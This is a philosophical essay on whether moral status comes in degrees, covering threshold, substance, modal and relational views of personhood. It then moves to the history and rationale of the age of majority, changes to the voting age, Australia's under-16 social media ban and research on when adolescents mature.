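The philosophers Richard Arneson and Jeff McMahan have both pressed the variations objection, which concerns differences on the same side of the line. Many people think the dolphin matters more than the mouse because it is two degrees higher, yet the adult is four degrees above the child and that is supposed to make no difference. If the capacity is important enough to confer status, it is unclear why having more of it stops counting at 5.

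The arbitrariness objection is about where the line is drawn. If the threshold is 5, a being at 5 is a person and a being at 4.9 is not, although the two are almost exactly alike. Wherever the threshold is set, the small difference in capacity between a being at the threshold and one just below it doesn't seem to explain why only the first is a person. Rawls's circle doesn't have this problem because its definition determines where the edge is, but nobody has a comparable definition of the minimum sense of justice.

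It is possible to answer one objection without answering the other. If moral status kept rising above 5, the variations objection would disappear, but someone would still have to explain why anything special happened at 5. Conversely, if Carter is right about respect, he has explained why people should ignore the differences above the minimum, but he hasn't explained where the minimum is. (Neither objection is about whether the theory has picked the right capacity. They would arise even if everyone agreed that it had.)

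McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, gives a reason to doubt that a particular threshold can be justified by its results. Many people believe that it can be permissible to abort a conscious fetus, but never to kill a human being with a severe cognitive disability for the benefit of others. If a threshold of psychological capacity is to explain both beliefs, it has to fall above conscious fetuses and below most human beings with such disabilities. McMahan thinks it would be remarkably lucky if a significant threshold fell just there. Premature infants, whose minds are no more developed than those of fetuses of the same age, would also be below it and some animals would be above it, so moving the threshold only changes which conviction one has to give up.

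### Why vagueness does not remove arbitrariness

Defenders of thresholds, including Carter and the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Thomas Christiano, often reply that the line is vague rather than arbitrary. No exact height separates tall people from everyone else, but some people are clearly tall. Similarly, some beings clearly have the capacities of a person and others clearly don't, even if there is no answer for a few in between.

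Floris and Timmer distinguish arbitrary thresholds from vague ones. A threshold is arbitrary if there isn't sufficient justification for putting it at one degree instead of another. It is vague if there is no fact about whether some degrees of the capacity are enough, though there is for other degrees. Knowing everything about a being in the vague range would not settle its status.

The distinction affects what one should do about doubtful cases. If the threshold is merely vague, people can keep the theory as it is and, as a precaution, treat beings in the zone as if they had the higher status. If the threshold is arbitrary, the theory itself has to change. McMahan changed his in 2002, giving an "intermediate moral status" to any being that it would be arbitrary to call either autonomous or not autonomous. On his view, this is the being's real status, not a precaution taken because its real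 status is unknown.

Ebert argues that the proposal doesn't solve the problem, and an example shows why it might not. If status equals the degree of the capacity below a threshold of 5 and is 10 above it, status jumps by about 5 at the threshold. Giving every being between 4.5 and 5.5 a status of 7 replaces that jump with two smaller ones, of 2.5 and 3, but then there are two lines to justify instead of one.

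Floris and Timmer make a similar point against vagueness. They say a vague zone must have edges, or it would spread over the whole scale. If the zone begins at 4.5, a being at 4.5 gets the benefit of the doubt and a being at 4.4 does not, which seems as arbitrary as the original line.

This argument overlooks the possibility that the edges of a vague zone are themselves vague. Nobody can say at exactly what height a man stops being a borderline case of tallness, yet not every man is a borderline case.

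Their other argument is better. Vagueness is harmless when little depends on it, as when a parent tells a child to come in when it gets dark. But a great deal is supposed to depend on being a person. McMahan describes the threshold between those who command respect and those who don't as "not so much a line as a chasm". If a being is in the vague zone, the decision about which side it belongs on may be arbitrary. Narrowing the zone leaves fewer such beings but doesn't make the decision about any of them easier to justify.

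### Why binary properties do not help

A theory might avoid the question of how much of a property is enough by choosing a property without degrees. Range properties do not help, because they depend on properties that do have degrees. Rawls's moral personality is binary, but someone still has to say how much of a sense of justice it requires.

Some binary properties may depend only on other binary properties. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor held that every living thing has moral status because it is a "teleological center of life", able to preserve itself and pursue its own good. Suppose this property is all or nothing and consists of a set of abilities that are also all or nothing. Taylor includes an organism's ability to reproduce its kind, and Floris and Timmer ask why that ability should belong in the set. Without a reason, it is arbitrary to say that one set of abilities confers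 moral status and a slightly different set does not.

This version of the objection is weaker than the original because one can often say what an ability contributes. A sterile mule keeps itself alive as well as a horse does, which is a good reason to leave reproduction out of the set. There is no similar reason to prefer degree 5 to degree 4.9.

The objection is also weaker against Ebert's proposal to base equality on the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, because that capacity may not have degrees. But the proposal would not help anyone who wants to rank persons above animals. Mice are very probably conscious, so Ebert would count them as the equals of human adults.

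### Why "any degree is enough" fails

One could instead keep a scalar property and say that any amount of it is enough for moral status, which makes a threshold unnecessary. Kagan, whose hierarchy starts from this idea, says that a being with any autonomy at all should have at least some rights.

There may still be a point at which autonomy begins, but a defender can say that this point is a matter of fact, like the temperature at which water freezes. It isn't arbitrary to respect the choices only of beings that can make choices, because a creature whose brain falls just short of what choosing requires has no choices to respect.

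Floris and Timmer accept the moral part of this reply but question the comparison with freezing. Physics explains why a small change in temperature produces ice at one point and not at another. No similar theory explains which mental abilities are enough for minimal autonomy. An experiment might show that an animal can remember two options and usually picks the one it likes better, but it can't show whether this is a minimal case of choice or falls just short of one, because that depends on what autonomy is.

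They also argue that the view has unwelcome results even if autonomy has a natural starting point. Its defenders have to say how status varies once autonomy has begun, and they have three main options. On the scalar version, status rises steadily with autonomy. On the curved version, it rises more and more slowly, approaching a maximum without reaching it. On the flat version, status is the same for any amount of autonomy.

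Simple formulas show what each version implies for the four beings. Let d be a being's degree of autonomy. Let its status be d on the scalar version, 10 × d ÷ (d + 1) on the curved version, and 10 for every autonomous being on the flat version.

| Being | Degree of autonomy | Scalar | Curved | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 2 | 2 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Dolphin | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Child | 6 | 6 | 8.6 | 10 |
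| Adult | 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |

On the scalar version, the child matters much less than the adult. The curved version brings them close together but does not make them equal. It also raises the mouse to almost three-quarters of the adult's status, because the curve is already quite flat at the mouse's position.

On the flat version, any autonomy is enough for full and equal status, so the child and the adult are equals. Arneson imagines a creature that sets itself a goal three times in its life, once every ten years, and each time the goal is to have lunch now. The flat version makes this creature the equal of every human adult. Few people would accept that, and anyone who does has given up the idea that persons are special. So anyone who wants to treat persons as equals but exclude the creature needs a threshold higher up the scale.

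### The moderate discontinuity view

Floris and Timmer conclude that theories of moral status need thresholds and that these thresholds are bound to be arbitrary. They propose making less depend on the thresholds.

They oppose what they call the strong discontinuity view, on which beings just above the threshold matter far more than beings just below it. Christiano, for instance, thinks a genuine threshold has to mark a very strong discontinuity. In their illustration of this view, a being at degree 4 has a moral status of 4, while a being at degree 6 has a status of 10.

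The moderate discontinuity view replaces this with two claims:

- **The Moderate Claim:** Between beings that are close to the threshold but on opposite sides of it, there is at most a moderate difference in status.
- **The Degree Claim:** Any large difference in status between beings on opposite sides of the threshold depends on how far they are from it, and not on the threshold itself.

The view comes in several forms. Status may keep rising above the line, or it may rise a little at the line and then stay level. It may also stop rising at the line without any jump, so that the threshold only marks where equality begins. The table below compares these forms with the strong view. The dolphin's 4 and the child's 10 in the "Strong" column are Floris and Timmer's figures, and the figures for the moderate forms are only illustrative.

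| Being | Degree | Strong | Moderate, still rising | Moderate, small jump then level | Moderate, level with no jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dolphin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Child | 6 | 10 | 6.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Adult | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

Suppose a being's status is the weight its interests receive, and people must choose between a harm of 20 units to the dolphin and a harm of 10 units to a human. On the strong view, the human's harm counts for 100 and the dolphin's for 80, so the human comes first, whether child or adult. On the form with a small jump, the human's harm counts for only 70, so the dolphin comes first. Without the jump, the human's harm counts for 50, and the dolphin still comes first.

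If status keeps rising above the threshold, whether a human's harm outweighs the dolphin's depends on which human it is. The adult's harm counts for 100, which is enough to outweigh it, but the child's counts for 65, which is not. The adult therefore has a large advantage over the dolphin only because she also has one over the child.

According to Floris and Timmer, this is a dilemma for anyone who holds both that persons are equals and that they are greatly superior to other animals. If the child and the adult are equals, neither can matter much more than the dolphin, because the child and the dolphin are both close to the line. If the adult does matter much more than the dolphin, she also matters more than the child. Hardly anyone accepts that, so Floris and Timmer recommend giving up the claim that persons are greatly superior. Humans would still come first when comparable interests were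 at stake. But people could not justify harming dolphins or great apes for entertainment or modest medical improvements, and protecting these animals' habitats could outweigh expanding farming or tourism.

### Must an arbitrary line be a small step?

The argument depends on the idea that a small difference between two beings cannot justify a large difference in how much they matter. This isn't true of every threshold. Countries attach great importance to the voting age because elections need a fixed rule, though few people believe that 18 is exactly right. Moral status is different if people discover it rather than create it. But Carter thinks that a person's status is, and ought to be, socially constructed. If he is right, people could defend a threshold for it as examiners defend a pass mark, as a reasonable choice among several.

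Floris and Timmer reject that defence because social conventions can just as easily support lines that exclude disabled people. Their worry is justified, but it doesn't show that every convention is equally bad. One could choose the line that wrongly excludes the fewest beings, but to know which exclusions are wrong, one would need a view of moral status that doesn't depend on the convention.

Even if small differences can't have large effects, the child could matter much more than the dolphin. Status might rise evenly from 4 at degree 4 to 10 at degree 6, and then stay level. Each tenth of a degree between 4 and 6 would add only 0.3, so no small difference in degree would make a large difference in status. All beings at degree 6 or above would be equals, and the child would count two and a half times as much as the dolphin.

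Floris and Timmer could reply that the steep slope also needs a justification, since the capacity counts three times as much between 4 and 6 as it does below 4, and not at all above 6. This is a reasonable challenge, but it raises the variations objection, not the arbitrariness objection. It also applies to their own view whenever they combine it with equality among persons, since the capacity then stops counting at 5. They would have to answer it themselves before using it against the slope.

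They could also say that degrees 4 and 6 are so close together that even a smooth rise from one to the other is too steep. A general argument about thresholds can't settle whether they are that close, because the answer depends on what the scale measures and on what dolphins and three-year-olds are like.

Their conclusion also applies only to the animals closest to the threshold. If the Moderate Claim is true, a theory that makes all persons equals can't rank them far above those animals, but it can still rank them far above animals well below the threshold. In the table, where status stays level above the threshold, a human counts 3.5 or 2.5 times as much as a mouse, depending on whether there is a jump.

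Even "moderate" is hard to define. Floris and Timmer say that the child's interests might count twice as much as the dolphin's under weak priority, and that they count two and a half times as much on the strong view in their example. If the acceptable limit is around there, the two views are not very far apart. Someone who thinks a human life is worth a thousand dolphins' lives would find both shocking.

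### The best reply for defenders of the threshold

The best reply starts with the child's position on the scale. Floris and Timmer put the child at 6 because of what she can do at three. Rawls looks to the capacity she will ordinarily develop. By that measure, she belongs near the adult, while the dolphin stays at 4.

Suppose that, on this measure, nearly all human beings are at 9 or above. Status could then rise from 4 at degree 4 to 10 at degree 9, and stay level from there. That is a rise of 1.2 per degree, only slightly faster than the rise of 1 per degree below 4. The child and the adult would be equals, and both would count two and a half times as much as the dolphin. The large difference in status between the child and the dolphin would come from the difference in their degrees of personhood, as the Degree Claim requires. Starting equality at 9 rather than 8.5 would still be somewhat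 arbitrary, but the choice would affect very few beings, and none of them by much.

This reply reconciles equality with superiority for most beings that exist, but it depends heavily on potential. A conscious fetus usually has the same potential as a three-year-old, so anyone who relies on the reply will find it harder to defend late abortion by appealing to the status of the fetus.

It also does nothing for human beings who have neither the capacity nor the potential. McMahan discusses people who are conscious but whose cognitive capacities and potential are no higher than those of the most psychologically developed animals. He says most people believe it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but nobody in our society would suggest killing one of these human beings for the same purpose, even to save several others. McMahan thinks no one has yet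 shown how to reconcile the two beliefs. On a scale of potential, these human beings would be near the chimpanzee and the dolphin, far from the child.

Rawls isn't committed to leaving them out, because he treats moral personality only as a sufficient condition for equal justice. He could accept another that they meet. But that condition, rather than the threshold, would then explain their equality. If the condition were a mental capacity, chimpanzees might meet it as well.

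## Accounts that reject degrees of personhood

In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan calls the human beings he compares with chimpanzees "radically cognitively limited". The term excludes ordinary infants, who will develop higher capacities, and people with dementia, who once had them.

### The argument from severe cognitive disability

If moral status depends on capacities, it is hard to see how these human beings could rank above chimpanzees:

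1. A being has a higher moral status than a chimpanzee only if it has higher psychological capacities than a chimpanzee, or the potential to develop them.
2. Some human beings have neither.
3. Therefore, some human beings do not have a higher moral status than a chimpanzee.

This problem affects thresholds as well as degrees. According to McMahan, philosophers first raised the issue on behalf of animals. They assumed that it is wrong to sacrifice a severely disabled human being for the benefit of others, and asked why it is permissible to sacrifice an animal with similar capacities. So someone can accept the conclusion by raising the chimpanzee's status rather than lowering the human being's, but that still makes the two equals, which most people deny.

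The first premise has some intuitive support. When McMahan asks his students why killing one of them would be worse than killing a squirrel, they mention self-consciousness, language, planning and the like. He can't recall any of them citing membership in the human species, though he allows that some might after reflection.

The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, doubts the second premise. She says she does not know what it means for a human being to have the cognition of an animal. McMahan answers by comparing capacities one at a time. A conscious fetus of seven months is not self-conscious, understands no signs and cannot reason about means and ends, while an adult chimpanzee has each of these capacities to some degree. If the fetus's brain permanently stopped developing at that point, the resulting human being would have less of each capacity than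 the chimpanzee.

Kittay also points out that some people with severe cognitive disabilities clearly appreciate music. McMahan replies that if no animal can do this, those people may not be radically cognitively limited in his sense. The second premise may therefore apply to fewer people than philosophers tend to assume, but it is probably true of some.

Anyone who wants to rank every human being above the chimpanzee has to deny the first premise and find another basis for moral status. The main candidates are a rational nature, the fact that someone could have been a person, and relationships with other people. Some philosophers would rather stop asking who is a person.

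Three cases are useful for testing these proposals: a newborn, an adult who will never regain consciousness, and a non-human as capable as we are. Kagan's example of the third is Superman. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, nobody thinks that belonging to another species makes Superman matter less.

### A rational nature

On the substance view, a person is a kind of thing, not a stage that a thing goes through. (In philosophy, a substance is an individual thing that can change while remaining the same thing.) Every human being has a rational nature, and nobody has more or less of it than anyone else. In *Personhood, Threshold and Equality*, Williamson (2020) explains this by distinguishing a natural capacity from its exercise. A newborn has the natural capacity for rational thought because she is human, but she differs from an adult in how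 far she can exercise it.

Williamson's main argument is that degrees of personhood would leave hardly any two persons equal. This is close to what Kagan calls the problem of normal variation. A threshold would prevent this, but Williamson thinks its defenders merely stipulate that differences above it don't count. They may have good moral reasons for wanting to treat people as equals, but he doubts that we must if we are not in fact equals.

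This is a serious objection for anyone who believes in both degrees of personhood and equality. But it does not show that human beings have a rational nature, or that having one matters if it is never expressed. A critic could also accept the inequality, as Williamson recognises.

A more everyday argument for the substance view comes from baby albums. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* notes that many albums now begin with an ultrasound scan at 12 weeks, and that most people would be surprised to hear that the scan doesn't show the same person who is now 18. But the scan could show the same individual before she became a person, just as a photograph of a judge at the age of six shows someone who was not yet a judge. Laitinen (2007), in *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood*, treats "person" as a word like "student" or "child", which can stop applying to someone who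 goes on existing.

The substance view gives clear answers in all three test cases. The newborn is fully a person, as is a fetus. *Principlism and Personalism* explains that personalist bioethics, a Catholic approach with a similar view of the person, holds that personhood begins at conception and that disability does not change it. The unconscious adult is a person for as long as she lives, but it doesn't follow that doctors must use every means to prolong her life. Superman is a person if members of his kind have a rational nature.

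Human beings who lack even the potential for high cognitive capacities are the hardest case for the view, and the ones it most needs to include. McMahan argues that because such human beings exist, these capacities are only statistically part of human nature. One could reply that these human beings are *supposed* to have the capacities, but that is a value judgement, which biology can't establish. McMahan is criticising a related view, on which lacking these capacities is a misfortune for a human being but not for an animal, but his objection applies equally well here. He adds that our remotest ancestors may have had minds more like those of present-day apes than like ours, and that we have no better claim than they do to represent the species.

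Enhanced animals are also difficult for these accounts. Suppose a dog slowly acquired the ability to reason, like Kagan's golden retriever that took a vitamin and began to write poetry. If it had a rational nature all along, other golden retrievers presumably have one too. Otherwise, the original dog must have ceased to exist and been replaced by a new individual. In *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2016) rejects this second possibility because the dog's biological life and conscious life would both have continued throughout.

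### Those who could have been persons

Kagan offers a different basis for ranking severely disabled human beings above animals with similar minds. In Kagan (2016), *What's wrong with speciesism?*, he argues that most people accept what he calls "modal personism", on which it also matters whether someone could have been a person, rather than favouring human beings simply for being human. A woman whose brain was damaged before birth could have been a person if she had developed normally, whereas a chimpanzee, on the usual assumptions, could not. Kagan says he is not confident that this view can be defended.

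It is also more modest than the substance view. McMahan's *On 'Modal Personism'* describes Kagan's aim as giving such a woman a *somewhat* higher status than an animal with similar capacities, which would not make her the equal of an ordinary adult. The view also keeps degrees, because Kagan suggests that some human beings came closer to being persons than others, and that this might affect how much they count.

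It is unclear why a missed possibility should affect anyone's status. Kagan observes that it can be rational to regret a lost good more if it nearly came about. DeGrazia agrees, but says this does not show that the missed possibility affects status. If his favourite football team loses because the kicker's last attempt bounces off an upright, he regrets it more than he would a wild miss, but the team still gets no points for the attempt.

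DeGrazia also compares two infants born without cerebral hemispheres. One lacks them because of an accident of development, and the other because of genes without which he could not have existed. On Kagan's view, only the first could have been a person, so only the first gets the higher status. But neither infant will ever be conscious, and it is hard to believe that the cause of their condition makes such a difference.

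Superman passes easily because he is already a person. A healthy newborn is a surprisingly difficult case, because Kagan restricts modal persons to those who could have been persons but no longer can be. This excludes the healthy newborn, who can still become one, but includes an infant who lacks cerebral hemispheres because of a developmental accident. McMahan finds it impossible to believe that this infant has a higher status than the healthy one.

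Kagan mentions that potential persons could be included as well, and McMahan thinks that would be more consistent. However, a mature fetus is closer to becoming a person than a severely disabled adult is. If closeness matters, a late abortion might be worse than killing the adult, a conclusion most people would reject. Dogs could also become modal persons if scientists found a way to enhance their minds. McMahan thinks that even the distinction between a newborn's internal potential and a dog's potential, which depends on outside help, is a matter of degree.

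The unconscious adult was once a person and would still be one if she had been luckier, so she seems to qualify. But in Kagan's theory a higher status gives more weight to a being's interests, and she may have few interests left to weigh. Kagan believes that even a plant has an interest in being watered, but DeGrazia doubts it. If DeGrazia is right, a high status may make very little difference to someone who will never feel or want anything again.

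### Relationships and recognition

Kittay bases moral status on social relationships rather than individual traits. Her daughter is somebody's child, and that relationship gives others reasons to care for her, however well or badly she reasons. On this view, an unconscious adult keeps her moral status because she is still a daughter or a sister. It is hard to explain, though, why these relationships should create obligations for strangers. A father's love gives him special reasons to protect his son, but a newborn whom everyone has abandoned has just as strong a claim not to be killed.

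Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum avoid part of this problem by appealing to the ability to take part in a certain kind of relationship. When a father answers his baby's babbling as if it were conversation, he is helping her take the first steps towards a person's life. They argue that being able to take part in this "person-rearing" raises a child's status, even if she has no more cognitive ability than a dog. An abandoned newborn has this ability even without a parent, but an adult who will never regain consciousness does not.

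Apes are a harder case for these accounts. Some apes have been raised among humans and taught to use language, and Laitinen notes a claim that at least five non-human animals trained in this way are persons. If the ability to take part in such a relationship counts in a human child who will never live independently, it is not obvious why it should count for less in an ape.

Other philosophers hold that personhood depends at least partly on recognition, which roughly means that others treat someone as a person. But recognition can't be the whole basis of a person's moral claims. Laitinen points out that if people had moral status only when others recognised them, a society of consistent racists would do nothing wrong, because its victims would have no status to violate. Newborns raise the same problem. According to anthropological studies discussed in Kilshaw's *Fluctuations and remaining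 bonds*, people in some societies continue to confer personhood on a child after birth. It would still be wrong to harm a newborn in such a society before others had recognised him.

Laitinen himself holds that someone's capacities create a duty to recognise her, and that this recognition makes her fully a person. People whom a racist society excludes are not yet full persons in this sense, but the exclusion wrongs them because they have the capacities. Superman would have the same claim to recognition on the day he landed. A newborn's potential also creates duties, including a duty to help her develop, but these are not the duties owed to an adult, just as a prince does not yet have the rights of a king.

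This view reintroduces unequal capacities, so Laitinen needs a reason to ignore the differences between persons. He borrows the idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to disregard other reasons. A soldier's orders give him a reason to obey and a reason not to act on his own view of what would be wisest. Similarly, a norm of equality could require people to respect everyone above a threshold and ignore their extra intelligence.

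Laitinen tentatively suggests that, for severely disabled human beings, a suitable relation to the capacities of a person might be enough, such as having them now, having had them in the past, or belonging to a species whose normal members have them. He thinks species may matter because lacking these capacities is a loss for a human being but not for a frog.

McMahan's objections to species norms make this doubtful. If the norm is a typical human adult, every infant counts as badly off. If the norm varies with age, the usual decline of extreme old age does not count as a misfortune. Laitinen admits that he has not worked out the details of this part of his account, which he would need to answer the argument from severe cognitive disability.

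### Doing without the concept

Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *The End of Personhood*, proposes that bioethicists stop talking about personhood. Bioethicists have often asked what a fetus, a patient or a machine has in common with persons, and inferred from the answer what people owe it. She argues that the concept is at best unhelpful and at worst harmful, and that it begs the question of who matters. She would instead ask directly how we ought to treat a being and why. Van Till and Bunnik (2024), in *The End of Personification*, summarise her proposal as using interests and sentience to help settle whether others can wrong a being, and respect to help settle what they owe it.

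Farah and Heberlein (2007), in *Personhood and Neuroscience*, had already argued that the concept of personhood matches no real category in the world. They think an evolved system in the brain makes people see persons automatically, which would explain why philosophers have failed to find a definition that is both specific and non-arbitrary. But the concept might still be useful even if it matches nothing in nature. Kramer, in *Prospects for Engineering Personhood*, replies to Blumenthal-Barby that we should also ask what we want personhood to be, as philosophers have done in proposing better concepts of race and gender. Matthews (2024), writing about dementia care in *Personhood, Dementia, and Bioethics*, argues that Blumenthal-Barby's case for silence applies only in limited, largely private settings.

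Her approach works well for the newborn, who can feel pain and enjoy being held, so there are good reasons to protect her whether or not she is a person. It also works for Superman, who has interests and can make his own decisions. The unconscious adult is a harder case because she feels nothing. Her earlier wishes and respect for the woman she was may still matter, but sentience alone gives no reason to keep her alive.

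The argument from severe cognitive disability can be made without the word "person", so dropping the word does not answer it. A man with a severe cognitive disability and a chimpanzee may feel the same pain and have equally strong interests in avoiding it. Anyone who thinks people owe the man more still has to explain why.

### Does the danger count against degrees?

Many people reject degrees of personhood because vulnerable human beings might be harmed if everyone accepted the idea. First Things' *Infanticide and the Deadly Threat of “Personhood Theory”* warns that nobody would have full moral status permanently if it depended on having certain capacities. *Human dignity in the Nazi era* connects attempts to grade human lives by personhood with the earlier idea of lives not worth living. McMahan thinks the issue has to be discussed, but concedes that raising it could lead to worse treatment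 of people with severe cognitive disabilities, who have often suffered neglect and cruelty.

This danger is real, but it doesn't show that there are no degrees of personhood. A belief can be true even if people would use it to justify terrible things. Someone who is certain that all human beings are equals can reasonably reject any theory that implies otherwise. But then her reason is her belief in equality, which she needs to defend without appealing to the danger.

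The historical examples also count against some all-or-nothing views. Williamson mentions slavery and the Holocaust as results of false beliefs about human beings, and says that dividing human beings into persons and non-persons makes more violations of human rights inevitable. Because that division is binary, someone who falls just short of personhood may lose every protection, whereas on a graded view she might keep most of them. Both views require someone to judge whether a vulnerable human being's mind is good enough.

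The danger of ranking people by personhood is a better argument for restricting institutions than for denying that personhood has degrees. Doctors and officials make mistakes about patients who cannot speak for themselves, and some have reasons to underestimate these patients, such as the cost of their care. A hospital could therefore forbid its staff to rank patients by personhood, even if its ethics committee believed that personhood comes in degrees. This rule would not require anyone to deny protection to nonhumans such as a chimpanzee or Superman.

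## The age of majority as a stand-in for capacity

A hospital that forbids its staff to rank patients by personhood accepts some inaccuracy in order to prevent mistakes and abuse. Legislators make a similar trade when they set an age of majority. A landlord or a court only has to check the Montréal student's date of birth, even though what matters is whether she can manage a lease or a lawsuit.

### What changes at majority

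Majority brings full legal capacity, including the powers the student gained on her birthday to sue and to rent a flat. Minors can already make some contracts, but on worse terms. *Age of Majority* (1971), a report by the Institute of Law Research and Reform in Alberta, divides minors' contracts into four groups. Contracts for necessaries, such as food or a winter coat, generally bound the minor to pay a reasonable price. A second group bound her unless she cancelled them, a third bound her only if she confirmed them after coming of age, and a fourth had no effect. These rules protected minors from bad bargains but also made sellers and lenders reluctant to deal with them.

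The age of majority is separate from the ages at which people gain particular rights and responsibilities. In England, a 17-year-old can drive a car, and children can be guilty of crimes from age ten. Americans are adults at 18 in most states but cannot buy alcohol until 21.

Even the moment of majority is set by convention. Under section 9 of the UK's *Family Law Reform Act 1969*, people reach a given age at the start of the corresponding birthday. Someone born at 11 p.m. therefore comes of age 23 hours before she has lived 18 full years.

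### Why it used to be 21

In 1967 an English committee under the judge John Latey traced the history of the age of majority, and a peer read part of its account in the House of Lords on 22 November. Between the ninth and eleventh centuries, people in Britain and northern Europe generally came of age at 15. After the Norman Conquest, mounted knights became more important and their armour grew heavier. By Magna Carta, in 1215, men who held land in return for knight service came of age at 21. The committee found "strong authority" for the view that this was the age at which a man could hold up his armour and lift a lance or sword at the same time.

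Other people came of age earlier. Tenants in socage, who held land without military duties, came of age at 15. Michael Stewart, the minister who opened the House of Commons debate of 20 November 1967, thought it had been sensible for a merchant's son to come of age when he could measure cloth and count money. That rule tested competence directly, whereas the age of 21 for knights was a proxy for strength.

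In 1660 Parliament converted military tenure into socage and set 21 as the age of full capacity for socage too. An age chosen for men who fought in armour became the age for nearly everyone. By the 1960s hardly any reformer defended the original reasons for choosing 21. The NSW Law Reform Commission said in *Report 6* that they "carry little weight", and its counterpart in Ontario thought 21 was special only because people had known it for so long.

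### Why legislators chose 18

Latey's committee concentrated on matters such as contracts, property, wills and marriage, and left out voting and criminal law. Its eleven members agreed on 44 of their 52 recommendations, including that people should be able to make a will and own land at 18. They split nine to two on the rest, which included letting 18-year-olds marry without their parents' consent and make binding contracts.

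Stewart argued that young people matured earlier physically, and probably emotionally, than a generation before. They also earned and saved more, and more of them continued their education after they could have left school. He mentioned a correspondent who had told the committee that the proper age of majority was 50. Stewart said that one could certainly believe that most people are incapable of managing their own affairs, but one could not run a society on that belief.

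Lord Henley, who opened the Lords debate, was less sure that a whole generation could grow up faster than the last. He argued more convincingly that parents' power to refuse consent had not stopped people under 21 from marrying imprudently, and that refusing credit to a mature 19-year-old put him at a serious disadvantage. He also noted that in Scotland, where young people had long had more legal capacity, there was no sign of pressure to protect 18-year-olds further. The two dissenters on the committee replied that young marriages were as fragile as ever and that requiring consent was a civilised way to discourage them.

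The committee also considered reducing protection year by year between 18 and 21. It concluded that this would defeat its own purpose, because tradesmen would treat all customers in this age range alike.

Parliament adopted 18 as the age of majority in the 1969 Act, which also allowed 16-year-olds to consent to their own medical treatment. Anyone aged 18, 19 or 20 when the new age took effect became an adult that day.

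In the United States the change came through the voting age. Benson and Morley, in *The Twenty-Sixth Amendment*, trace the dispute to 1942, when President Roosevelt lowered the age for military service to 18 while every state still required voters to be 21. The Vietnam War made the difference much harder to defend. In 1970 Congress lowered the voting age to 18 for all elections, but the Supreme Court held that it could do so only for federal ones. States that kept 21 for their own elections would then have had to run two systems. In March 1971 the Senate passed the Twenty-Sixth Amendment unanimously and the House approved it by 401 votes to 19 (Congressional Research Service, *The Twenty-Sixth Amendment and Reduction of the Voting Age*, 2025). Enough states had ratified it by 1 July.

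The Senate's report gave three main reasons for letting people vote at 18: they were mature enough, they already had most of an adult's responsibilities, and voting would give them a peaceful way to influence society. Only the first is about competence. A conscript's service, for example, shows little about how well he can judge a tax policy, but it is a good reason to give him a say in who sends him to war.

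Courts have held that the Twenty-Sixth Amendment applies only to voting, so states may still set higher ages for jury service, public office and drinking. Most states lowered their age of majority to 18 soon after the amendment was ratified.

### Current limits for voting and social media

British legislators are now having a similar argument about voting at 16. The Representation of the People Bill would let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in UK-wide elections. In September 2026, Stephen Morgan MP announced that he had voted for it at its third reading, the last main stage in the Commons. When the House of Lords began examining the bill in detail, Lord Udny-Lister, a Conservative peer, objected that 16-year-olds would be able to vote but not to stand for election, as Llewelyn reports in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age*. Lord Murphy, a former Labour minister,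 replied that Scotland and Wales had allowed voting at 16 for some time and "the world hasn't collapsed".

Two other peers proposed 17 to find out why the government had chosen 16, according to the list of amendments to the *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). One of them, Baroness Coffey, suspected that the government simply expected to gain votes. *Votes at 16* (2026), from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, still described the measure as a bill on 28 October 2026. Even if it becomes law, 16-year-old voters will remain minors for most other purposes.

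Australia has drawn a line at 16 for a different purpose. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. The duty falls on the companies, and neither children nor their parents break the law if a child stays online. Within days the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Insights, in *Ten Months Logged Out?*

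The effect on children has been smaller than that figure suggests. *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*, in Khaama Press, reports an evaluation by the national regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. In the first three months, the share of children under 16 with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using social media at all fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. A separate *BMJ* study followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and found too little evidence to conclude that the law had any substantial early effect. Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September 2026.

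The Australian government has compared its under-16 social media ban to a minimum drinking age, iTnews reports in *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Noah Jones, a teenage witness in a High Court challenge to the law, rejects the comparison. In *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*, he told CBS News that he understands drinking laws but not why his age group should be "blocked from information". Supporters of the ban can reply that it mainly restrains companies whose products are designed to be hard to stop using. On that view, the ban would be justified even if many 15-year-olds used social media as sensibly as their parents.

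### What developmental research shows

Psychologists can give legislators several answers about the right age, because different abilities mature at different ages. In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) studied 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They measured cognitive capacity, the basis of logical thinking, with tests of abilities such as memory and verbal fluency. They also measured psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. On average, cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around 16, but psychosocial maturity did so only after 18. They conclude that it is reasonable to set one age for decisions people make calmly and a later one for decisions that depend heavily on self-control under pressure.

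In *A Canonical Trajectory of Executive Function Maturation from Adolescence to Adulthood* (2023), Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues combined four datasets on 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Executive functions are the abilities people use to control their thinking, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a habitual response. Across 23 measures from 17 tasks, these abilities improved quickly between ages 10 and 15 and stabilised at adult levels between 18 and 20.

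Studies of the brain give different ages again. In *Topological Turning Points Across the Human Lifespan*, Alexa Mousley and colleagues (2025) used scans of roughly 4,000 people, from newborns to 90-year-olds, to study how the connections between brain regions are organised. They found that the pattern of change shifts at around 9, 32, 66 and 83. They call the years from 9 to 32 adolescence, but these shifts do not measure whether someone can understand a lease, so they do not show that people under 32 should not sign one.

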